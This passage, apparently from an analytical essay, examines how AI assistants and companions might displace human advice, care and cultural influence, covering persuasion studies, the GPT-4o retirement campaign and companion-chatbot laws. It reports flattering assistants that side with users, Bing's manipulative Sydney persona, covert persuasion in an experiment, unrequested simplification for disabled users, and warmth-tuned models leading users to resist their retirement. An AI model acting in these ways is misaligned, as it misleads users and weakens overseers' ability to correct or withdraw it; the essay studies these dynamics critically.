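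This is a good defence of the definition but a weaker one of the measurements. The raters could seldom see anyone's values, so they had to treat delegation itself as a warning sign, which can flag cases like the hungry person with the report. The researchers found that their grading program sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase such as "you know best". Calling the result "potential" is fair, as long as nobody reads the figures as a count of people harmed.

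The word "authentic" is also hard to apply, because people's values change, often through argument. Someone who stops defending the forest after hearing a strong case for new housing has changed their mind, but under the definition, someone pressed into the same view without noticing has been disempowered. The two cases can look the same to an observer, and perhaps to the person involved.

A user's satisfaction with an AI assistant doesn't show that relying on it is harmless. *Situating Vulnerability* points out that damage to beliefs and judgement typically doesn't appear during the conversation, so a satisfied user may not have discovered it yet. Also, someone who agreed to rely on an assistant because they thought it was impartial hasn't really agreed to rely on one that takes their side to please them.

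Trying to protect people can be disrespectful. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) tested how models answer users who mention a disability. Human raters compared pairs of answers to the same question without knowing which answer followed a disclosure. In 65% of comparisons, they judged that content had been simplified without the user asking. An assistant trained to protect its users' judgement might similarly withhold a straight answer from a grieving or anxious adult who was able to weigh it.

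As gentler options, Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally ask users how the arrangement is working, or remember a user's values to serve them better. But *AI and My Values* (2026) warns that an AI can mirror someone's values perfectly and still act against their interests. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, also proposes courses in which students get fooled by an AI in low-stakes tasks and so learn when to check it. These courses leave the choice with the user, but the only evidence for them so far is one teacher's informal observations.

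The objection is strongest when a decision is small, easy to undo and affects only the person who delegated it, such as what to have for lunch. A message about a marriage meets none of these conditions. A wife may be content to let an assistant write to her husband during an argument, but he has not agreed to argue with an assistant and may not know that he is doing so.

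## How private reliance could reduce human influence over society

A husband who is unknowingly arguing with his wife's assistant has lost some influence over his marriage. The same thing could happen in millions of homes without changing how a country is run, because most private conversations affect only a few people. Kulveit and colleagues connect private life to society through culture, in which they include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Applied to advice, care and company, their argument has five premises:

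1. People shape each other's beliefs and values, partly through advice, care and friendship.
2. Ideas have needed people to carry them, so ideas that ruined their carriers tended to die out.
3. If AI systems produce, pass on and select more of people's ideas, that check weakens.
4. Culture can then drift away from what serves people.
5. People who grow up in such a culture, or get used to it, are less likely to resist losing influence in politics and the economy.

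Few people would dispute the first premise, but it doesn't explain why a change of adviser should matter to anyone outside the conversation. It could matter because friends give different bad advice, so the effects partly cancel out across many people. Suppose 10,000 people are wondering whether to leave their home towns, and each asks a friend. Some friends make leaving about ten percentage points more likely, and others make it about ten points less likely. If these leanings are independent and equally likely to go either way, the average leaning of *n* friends is typically about 10/√*n* points. For 10,000 friends that is 0.1 points, which changes the number who leave by about ten. If everyone instead asks the same assistant, and it leans ten points towards leaving, about 1,000 more people leave.

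The errors in friends' advice only partly cancel out across a society, because people share many prejudices. Some of an AI assistant's errors would cancel out too if it told people what they wanted to hear, since it would err in different directions for different users. But if everyone consults the same adviser, a mistake that would be trivial in one friend can affect a whole country.

### Ideas and the people who carry them

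The second premise comes from research on cultural evolution, which compares the spread of ideas to the spread of genes. Some ideas, such as recipes, money and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by force. Both kinds have depended on people to survive, and communities with very damaging customs tended to lose out to their rivals, so their customs disappeared with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a guardrail against the worst ideas. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today.

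The risk that a harmful custom will destroy the community practising it is a weak safeguard against such customs. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for centuries without destroying the communities that practised it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was far from perfect, and that harmful customs often survive because they also bring some benefit. The premise that ruinous ideas died out in this way is hard to test, because nobody can count the ones that left no record.

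Private advice has a similar but quicker check, because human advisers often live with the results. A sister who urges the woman in the invented case to leave her husband may have to put her up for a month, and may be more careful the next time someone asks for advice. She also learns how things turned out, which an assistant trained on its users' immediate ratings does not. If people stopped advising each other, they would lose this check long before any community collapsed.

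### Selection and speed

The printing press changed how ideas spread, but people still had to write the books, choose among them and repeat what they had read. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could gradually replace people in all of these roles. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) adds that people work out what they value by talking to others, and that AI companions, therapists and mentors could take over those conversations. Sahoo considers this the most profound way for AI to displace people from culture, but gives no data on how far it has gone.

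Once AI systems help to create and distribute ideas, ideas that they can easily process and pass on have an advantage, whether or not those ideas are good for people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so text about Sydney entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

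Sydney did little harm, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to stop the character from reappearing. The example also shows people selecting against something they disliked. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that people are choosing which AI systems survive, even as AI influences which ideas do. Their choices limit how far culture could drift, but only in directions that users or companies notice and dislike.

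Science offers more direct evidence for the third premise. Peer reviewers help decide which papers a journal or conference accepts, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-generated reviews are already affecting the criteria applied to all papers, including those written without AI. According to an estimate in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), language models could have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences. Editors can still overrule a review, but only if they notice that something is wrong with it.

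Kulveit and colleagues describe speed as a separate danger. Even if people's tastes still decided what succeeded, AI could try out far more versions of a story, slogan or conspiracy theory and find the most compelling ones sooner. Societies normally develop "cultural antibodies", the paper's term for a shared understanding of a new danger and how to handle it. Most people took years to learn to ignore emails offering them a prince's fortune, for example. If new tricks arrive every week, people may not have time to learn. AI could also help people recognise the tricks, so it is unclear whether the extra speed would do more to help the tricks spread or to help people resist them.

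All of this can happen even when AI only assists people. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Suppose a columnist who advises wives uses an assistant to answer fifty letters a day instead of five. The drafts side with the letter-writer slightly more often than the columnist would, and she is too busy to change them. Her column reaches many more readers than her slower rivals' columns do, and it gives those readers a harsher view of husbands than her own.

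Human culture might still flourish in such a world. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence in the countries where they live. In the most extreme version, AI systems could sustain an ideology hostile to humans even if it had hardly any human supporters.

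### How culture affects politics and the economy

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that governments and markets would correct cultural drift. First, the influence these systems have on each other can do harm as well as good. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

Second, using one societal system to repair another can move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they depend on the state, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. If it regulates what AI systems may say in order to protect people, it gains power over how they understand the world. Giving voters more control over the government would help with both problems, but would also make the government more exposed to any influence AI has had on voters' opinions.

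Third, companies, governments and individuals all have their own reasons to replace people with AI, so human influence could weaken in several parts of society at once. Kulveit and colleagues mention people who, out of self-interest, are already trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI.

The fifth premise doesn't require anyone to be deceived. A town might vote on whether to raise taxes to keep human staff in its care homes. Voters who enjoy spending their evenings with an AI companion may see little reason to pay more. The care homes would then employ fewer people, fewer families would see what human care is like, and the next proposal would get even less support. One of Kulveit's co-authors thought the most worrying case was a spreading belief that people should hand over as much power to AI as possible, as quickly as possible.

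Davidson asked why the three systems, which start out fairly good, would not help keep each other that way. This is a serious objection, because feedback can strengthen a good arrangement as easily as a bad one. For example, a town that voted to keep its care workers might come to value them more. To answer him, Kulveit and colleagues need their third reason, that AI pushes each system in the same direction from outside. Their argument then depends on how strong that pressure is compared with people's wish to keep things as they are, which nobody has measured.

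### Whether people with money would keep control of culture

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that it will lose this constraint if their work is no longer needed. But he argues that even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, people's spending will decide what succeeds if they have far more money than AI systems do. An ideology that favoured human extinction would no longer be held back by the deaths of its supporters, but it would still struggle to find people willing to pay for it.

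He also expects people to learn from each other's mistakes. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who do well by choosing things that help them flourish. He says this argument is not conclusive, and that very anti-human cultures could develop if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection.

Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore influences what customers want to buy. He added that influence doesn't require wealth, citing anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have little money but affect right-wing discussion in America and even, he thought, the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing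 the culture, and so would control this influence too. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that the owners might be shareholders in companies competing to make the most effective clickbait.

Davidson's point about copying works best when the harm is obvious. People learn from a neighbour who loses his house through online gambling, but they wouldn't notice if he had become a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier, or if his brother no longer knew what was going on in his life. More importantly, copying people who flourish protects welfare but not influence over society, because those people might be letting an assistant make most of their decisions.

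Davidson also doubted that culture would change so radically, because such changes have often happened as older generations died, and he expects people to live much longer. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their cultural influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the institutions that shape opinion. On this view, AI could cause almost everyone to lose influence in the same way.

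A commenter in the same discussion had a different reason for optimism. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to much of what it stood for, because no writer who flattered aristocrats was as witty. The commenter expected advanced AI to make wit plentiful. Suppose groups that favour human control pay for 1% of the AI systems producing content, and groups that favour AI control pay for the rest. If 1% is enough to make material about as engaging as anything can be, the two sides compete on equal terms, and people can choose the message they prefer. The commenter also hoped that AI writers would persuade people to give up power only if that was right, since Voltaire had succeeded partly by being right about a lot of things.

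This is a good reply to the fear that the side with more money would drown out the other. But it assumes that people's preferences don't depend on what they have been reading, which Kulveit denies. It also applies better to published material than to private advice. A reader can compare two essays, but a woman asking for advice about her marriage hears from only one assistant.

### Experiments on persuasion

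The third and fourth premises assume that AI can change what people think. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in fairly ordinary conditions. In the study, 3,160 American voters used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of these people also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

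| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text naming basic income, per conversation on it | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

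The hidden version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics on the home page. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Users of the hidden version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

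This is strong evidence against the idea that a company could easily change a nation's politics with a few secret instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of online survey experiments, had questioned whether people would sustain demanding political discussions outside a study. But Velez and colleagues deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive than instructions alone would make it.

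The result is less reassuring about personal advice, because people bring up their own problems and discuss them at length. Velez and colleagues cite data showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. In Anthropic's earlier sample, users asked for personal guidance in 6% of conversations. The samples are not directly comparable, but they suggest that AI has many more opportunities to affect how people live than how they vote. Culture also includes views about what makes a good marriage and what children owe their parents.

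AI can also affect what people do without changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some of them talked for about seven minutes to an AI instructed to get them to sign a real petition. In the second experiment, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it.

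The participants were paid, and signing a petition takes little effort. The AI also had instructions to persuade, unlike the AI in the donation experiment, which had no clear effect on how much people gave. Even so, the finding is relevant to the fifth premise, because resisting a loss of influence takes action as well as disapproval. Many people sign things or go to meetings because a friend asked them to. If they spend less time with that friend and their assistant never brings up the subject, they may still disapprove but not act.

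Conversations with an AI can change people's opinions even when nobody has told it to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found this in spoken conversations, where the size and direction of the change depended on the AI's stance. Across the 4,088 conversations in *DeliberationBench* (2026), people's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another, on a scale from 0 to 10. These averages ignore direction, and people rarely give identical answers twice, so some of the movement is probably noise. The findings support the third premise, but they don't show that the new opinions serve people worse than the old ones.

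### Whether AI makes people more alike

If AI passes on culture, people who use it should start to resemble it. The clearest evidence comes from vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The researchers estimated how common the words would have been without ChatGPT and attributed the rise to it.

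The same paper links the overuse of these words to training on human feedback. The tastes of a fairly small number of people who rated answers may therefore have changed how millions of others talk. No one intended this, and it illustrates the third premise on a small scale. It doesn't support the fourth premise, because people are no worse off for using words like "delve".

The effect on speech is also limited. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined unscripted spoken English and found only a moderate and selective shift towards AI's vocabulary, much weaker than the shift in writing. Some of the words may already have been growing more popular, in which case AI amplified a trend that people had started.

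People can use the same words without having the same ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve data problems. The code became more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches had. However, contestants have a strong reason to try something different because the best solution wins, while someone writing a wedding speech or comforting a friend does not.

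Experiments on writing suggest that content can converge too. *Technohybridism* (2026) lists several, including one in which ideas from AI made individual stories more creative, as judged by raters, but also more similar to one another. The help that benefited each writer therefore left readers with less variety. In another experiment, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Most of this research covers single sessions or limited samples, so it can't show whether people's own ideas converge over several years.

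*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes experiments in which slight errors of judgement grew into larger biases as people kept interacting with AI, and people did not realise how much the AI had contributed. It argues that whole populations could drift in the same way. That is a large extrapolation from laboratory tasks, and people outside a laboratory also hear from friends, newspapers and teachers who might correct them.

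People can also influence chatbots. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed a disputed question with an ordinary chatbot. Their opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's answers shifted clearly towards their opinions, and the average gap between the two fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7. If assistants mostly behave like this, people will keep their different opinions and hear fewer objections to them.

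People could have less and less effect on each other's opinions even if opinions across society stayed as varied as ever. Studies that measure how uniform opinions are can't detect this loss of influence. For example, a woman's view of her marriage might stay the same for five years because her assistant agrees with it, when her sister would have persuaded her to change it within the first year.

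### What the gradual scenarios leave out

In August 2026 Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He thinks both simply extend present trends into the future, and he lists five kinds of social process that they omit or barely develop:

- Interpretation. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change the outcome. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.
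- Mobilisation and countermobilisation. People organise for and against new technology, as the Luddites did when they broke machines, or the American screenwriters' union did when it demanded rules on AI in 2023.
- Path dependence and lock-in. Early choices can be hard to reverse, such as the width of railway tracks.
- Differences between countries. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different effects.
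- Social psychology. Some people will become attached to AI, while others will resist it because they feel that it threatens their freedom, a reaction psychologists call reactance.

Several of these processes could produce the opposition that he finds missing from gradual scenarios. Jedlička expects people who anticipate advanced AI to react strongly enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". If enough people believed a prediction of disempowerment and acted on it, they could then prevent it from coming true.

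Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mainly to explain why a state with powerful AI could suppress it. They propose ways for people to resist, but don't include resistance in their forecast. Adding Jedlička's five processes would not necessarily make disempowerment less likely. Lock-in would make disempowerment harder to reverse, and people attached to their AI companions might organise to defend them, as Replika's customers did. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment and that he has not provided a method for working out which paths are likely.

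Reactance also arises only when something feels like a threat to a person's freedom. A bossy assistant might provoke it, but one that agrees with its user and remembers her birthday probably won't.

### Whether a peaceful decline could be good

Some people would not regard the conclusion as bad even if all five premises were true. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's January 2025 announcement of the paper, compared humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost much of their relative power, but their lives did not necessarily get worse, and most other people eventually lived far better. Barnett argued that the interests of AI systems might count too. If so, people could take an impartial view and let AI systems gain influence, as parents do with their children, provided that it happened peacefully and lawfully.

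Barnett expects people to live on income from land, businesses and investments, much as pensioners do now, with the law protecting their property. Any individual today is helpless against the combined strength of everyone else, but most people do not live in fear of it because they belong to a legal system that protects them. In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he said that "disempowerment" could mean different things, one of which is a future where people live very well on less than 1% of the world's income. He thought this future was acceptable and roughly what to expect, and complained that using one word for both good and bad outcomes makes it easy to show that disempowerment could happen and then imply that it would be terrible.

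Critics mostly attacked the assumption that the decline would stay peaceful. One asked what people could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Another asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have protected their habitats from humans by setting up laws. If AI systems earned higher returns on their investments than people did, they might end up owning nearly everything. Barnett's pensioners are safe partly because the people who run the courts are human and expect to be old themselves. Mowshowitz thinks humanity probably wouldn't survive for long after gradually handing over control.

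Barnett's argument also fits the economy better than it fits culture or private life. Other people gained from the aristocrats' loss. For AI systems to gain in a similar way, they would need experiences or interests of their own, which is highly uncertain, and the change would have to benefit them. Cultural drift need not benefit anyone, because in an evolutionary account ideas spread when they are good at spreading. If the woman's assistant feels nothing, it gains nothing from her sister's lost say in the marriage. The woman may be better off, and the company that sells the assistant certainly is, but an impartial observer would have to weigh their gains against the sister's loss in the ordinary way.

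## Whether people would notice the change and could reverse it

A harmful change is much less dangerous if people can see it coming and undo it. The view that they couldn't combines three claims: people would not notice the change, they would notice but not act, or they would act too late. A good survey might refute the first claim without refuting the other two.

### Noticing, acting and acting in time

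Kulveit and colleagues give two main reasons why people might not notice the change. Many social systems have no outside standard for measuring how well they serve people. Prosperity could also hide the change, because citizens who enjoy less crime and better public services have little reason to ask who is making the decisions. Sahoo adds that people govern the economy and the state by values they get from their culture, so if the culture drifts, their standards drift with it. For example, a girl who grows up in a town where nobody calls anyone about their troubles won't find that odd.

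People have already noticed the change in a general way. CBS News has covered gradual disempowerment for a general audience, and in Pew's survey about twice as many Americans thought chatbots hurt lonely people as thought they help. But someone can suspect that AI is making people lonelier without noticing that their own family calls less often.

The second claim could hold even if everyone noticed the change. A father may think an AI companion is bad for his son's friendships and still allow it, because every other boy in the class has one. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem on a larger scale. Limits on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get around the limits. If only some countries accept limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. The paper therefore describes such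 limits mostly as stopgaps.

Experts may avoid the subject too. In a 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argued that the risks of AI are painful to think about, including for people who build it and want to believe they are doing good. In his view, this makes them receptive to ideas that relieve the discomfort, such as the idea that AI replacing humanity would be desirable or is inevitable anyway. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, and it doesn't show who is right, because an expert can find a danger unpleasant to think about and also have good reasons to think it unlikely. Davidson examined the argument about gradual disempowerment closely and still disagreed with much of it.

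The third claim is that people do respond, but only after they have lost the means to recover. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society became aware of the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction "slowly and painfully", and they expect AI to produce subtler versions of all three.

The usual reply is that societies have adapted to every earlier technology, but adaptation can take decades. Smoking is an encouraging example because it declined even though it was addictive, profitable, socially expected and defended by a powerful industry. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with little more than one in ten today. But strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer had appeared by 1950, so the decline took most of a lifetime. Australia began barring under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025, nearly twenty years after Facebook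 opened to the general public.

These examples are good evidence that people sometimes act, but weaker evidence that they will act in time. Smokers who wanted to stop did not need cigarettes to live. Earlier technologies also still relied on people to pass on culture, so there was always someone who could change course. Whether a late response to AI would succeed depends on how much people can still do without it by then.

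### What must survive

To return to relying on each other, people would need the wish to do so, others willing to help, the skills to help, and institutions to organise that help. Advice, care and companionship depend on these to different degrees.

Advice between friends should be the easiest to restore, because most people can give it and it needs no institution. But friends' knowledge of each other goes out of date. If the woman in the invented case rings her sister after five years, the sister may be delighted, but she has missed the counselling, the second job and the husband's apology. Her first few pieces of advice may be poor, and the assistant, which has a record of all of it, will seem wiser. The sisters could catch up in a few long evenings if both wanted to.

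Professional care depends much more on institutions. A state can cancel an AI system's permission to prescribe in a day, but training a dermatologist takes more than ten years. If few young doctors had entered the field for a decade, there would also be fewer specialists to teach new ones. Families could also find it difficult to resume caring for relatives. A daughter who has never helped anyone wash may be willing to learn, but by then she may live two hundred miles away because she chose her home assuming a machine would provide the care.

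People may struggle to give up AI companions because they want to return to them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, describes people who left an AI partner and then went back. One woman had begun to doubt that the relationship was authentic but could not stay away for even a few days: "It feels like taking drugs." A man who had left out of shame went back because he was lonely. Another participant returned after about a year, and thought they would have needed AI companions less with a more active social life or a partner.

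Interviews like these can't show how many people leave for good, but they suggest that giving up a companion is hard for someone who has nobody else, and the longer a whole circle of friends has been using AI, the more people will be in that position. The evidence for ordinary assistants is more hopeful. People who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks were still a little less lonely two weeks later, but most of their friends were still available to talk.

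### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice removed a popular model that people were attached to. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, having withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that spring. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% of them expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many also objected to having had no choice, and one said, "I want to be able to pick who I talk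 to."

OpenAI relented almost at once. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said on 8 August that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models. Only paying users got the model back, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told reporters the company had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day, but also that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with the chatbot.

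In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, even when the user had selected a particular model, such as GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (100,000 people for every 100 million daily users) and that newer models offered similar warmth.

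This time the campaign was better organised but achieved less, and OpenAI went ahead on the planned date. A petition begun in April 2025 passed 20,000 signatures. Users posted proof that they had cancelled subscriptions, and the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others tried to build their own replacements.

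The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after OpenAI withdrew the model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a vigil in late February at which about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters. The main petition had 23,930 signatures by October, while another, asking OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for research, had 472. The campaigners had first asked OpenAI to bring the model back. They now asked only for a promise not to delete it, and OpenAI had not replied.

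Campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure because free users could not choose GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to newer models. This is a fair objection to using the figure as a measure of demand, since it counts only people who wanted the model enough to pay for it and select it by hand.

### What the withdrawal shows

For at least some users, the attachment was real and went beyond liking good answers. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. Only 2.3% of all classifiable posts were mainly about finding alternatives. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so the most devoted users count heavily in these figures. GPT-4o mini, a smaller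 model related to GPT-4o, classified the posts. So far, its classification of reasons has had only preliminary reliability checks, and its other classifications have had none.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment a safety problem in itself. If ratings favour warmth, and warmth leads users to defend a model, the company will find its warmest models the hardest to withdraw. This doesn't require GPT-4o to have wanted to survive. OpenAI had reasons to withdraw it, since families had sued the company over the model, and OpenAI counted less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements.

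Users had influence as customers, but OpenAI made the decision. It gave in to them in August 2025, when many complained at once and some were paying, but not in February 2026, when there were fewer of them and the company had already decided. OpenAI promises businesses that build products on its models at least three or six months' notice before it retires most models, while ChatGPT's users had about two weeks. Those businesses will lose the last main versions of GPT-4o in January 2027. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans complained again that the replacement was worse, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026).

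Companies could keep such decisions reversible. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, and 量子位 notes that Anthropic still lets paying users talk to Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Saved weights preserve the AI's side of a relationship, but no company can store a friendship in the same way.

The case is a weaker test of the three claims than it looks. People noticed the loss of GPT-4o because it was sudden, complete and happened to all of them on the same day, whereas a loss of human contact is gradual, partial and happens to people at different times. They also acted quickly, but they were asking for more contact with an AI. Neither Lai nor Wu could tell from the posts whether anyone who lost GPT-4o began ringing friends more often. OpenAI offered users a warmer setting on its new models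 in place of the old model. The episode does show that one company can end a great many AI relationships in a day, so a government that wanted to reverse displacement quickly would find it easier to withdraw the AIs than to restore human contact.

### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators for culture. Some are already available in part:

| Proposed indicator | Who tracks it now |
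|---|---|
| Share of widely consumed content made by people and by AI | One-off estimates for particular kinds of text, such as peer reviews |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Pew, Gallup and Elon University, with differing questions; depth is less well covered |
| Changes in how culture passes between people | Researchers studying vocabulary in speech and writing |
| AI's ability to move people emotionally, persuade them or create ideologies | Researchers running persuasion experiments; little on new ideologies |
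| Monitoring of AI's influence on its users | Anthropic, for its own model |

Most of these studies are one-offs. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in the same way for years, and surveys so far have used different definitions of an AI companion.

Anthropic's monitoring comes closest to an early warning. Besides distortion, *Who's in Charge?* rates conversations for reliance on AI. At the lowest level, AI is one resource among many and the person functions normally without it. At the moderate level, the person takes many problems to AI and is distressed when it isn't available. A company could publish the share of users at each level every quarter, but it would be assessing its own product, and transcripts show only what users told the AI.

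None of the proposed indicators measures what happens to the people who are no longer asked for advice. A national survey could cheaply measure this by asking, "In the past month, how many people asked for your advice about something personal?" If the average fell by a third over five years, people would have lost a good deal of influence over each other, whether or not they felt lonely. The question would also capture the effect on people who never use AI. The survey alone couldn't show that AI caused the fall, but comparing towns or age groups that took up AI at different times would help.

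A government or a company would also have to decide beforehand what result would make it act. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how far human influence can decline before it is badly compromised. Without an agreed threshold, people can easily explain away each small decline.

### Changing the product

The most direct remedy is an assistant that encourages users to talk to other people. When the woman asks for the fourth time whether to leave, it might ask whether her sister knows and offer to help her plan how to begin the call. There is some evidence that such help works, since people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. There is little evidence that asking about her sister would help, and users may start to skip a repeated suggestion to "talk to someone you trust". An assistant could also do harm by sending someone back to a relative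 who frightens them.

The kind of personalisation may also matter. If personalising a chatbot with a questionnaire instead of past conversations does keep people comfortable asking friends and experts, developers could change whom people turn to without having the chatbot tell users to consult others. But they would have to give up the chatbot's memory, a feature customers like.

Developers could apply the same idea to endings. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined discussions in five online communities of AI companion users and proposed endings that direct people towards human contact and help them practise social skills. No major platform had deliberately designed endings this way. Advance warning also seems to help. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with AI reduced their sense of loss, especially among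 the more attached. But nobody has shown that such warnings lead people to seek more human contact.

Training on users' judgements a month later, instead of their immediate ratings, might catch some of the advice they come to regret, but it wouldn't take account of the sister's opinion, however long the delay. Developers could also ask users whether they had talked to anyone else about the problem. That would come closer to measuring displacement, but someone would have to decide that talking to others is good even for users who would rather not.

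Children are still learning to comfort and advise each other, which is a better reason for limits on minors than simple protection. A rule that applies to everyone also solves the father's problem, because no boy is left out. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, which would have been a good opportunity to find out whether they talked more to each other or moved to another chatbot. Limits on companions alone may achieve little, since teenagers can confide in a general assistant. Limits for minors also depend on knowing who is a child. OpenAI has introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18, but any such system will misjudge some people.

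Reminders that the user is talking to a machine are the easiest remedy to introduce, but probably the least effective at stopping AI from displacing human contact. They would help someone who had mistaken an AI for a person, but the woman has never made that mistake. A reminder to take a break might shorten a very long session, but she types for only twenty minutes a night, which is enough to replace a call to her sister.

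### What the law requires

Companion-chatbot laws rely heavily on reminders all the same. New York's has been in force since November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, since January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The table gives the American laws as they first took effect, and the Chinese rules as drafted:

| | California | New York | China (draft) |
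|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that it is AI | If they might reasonably be misled; always for known minors | At the start, and every three hours | Prominently, and again if they seem over-reliant |
| Reminders to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | None | After two hours of continuous use |
| Risk of suicide or self-harm | A protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol, including referral to crisis services | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
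| Extra rules for minors | Measures against sexually explicit material | None | A guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Replacing human contact | Not covered | Not covered | Companies may not make it a design goal |

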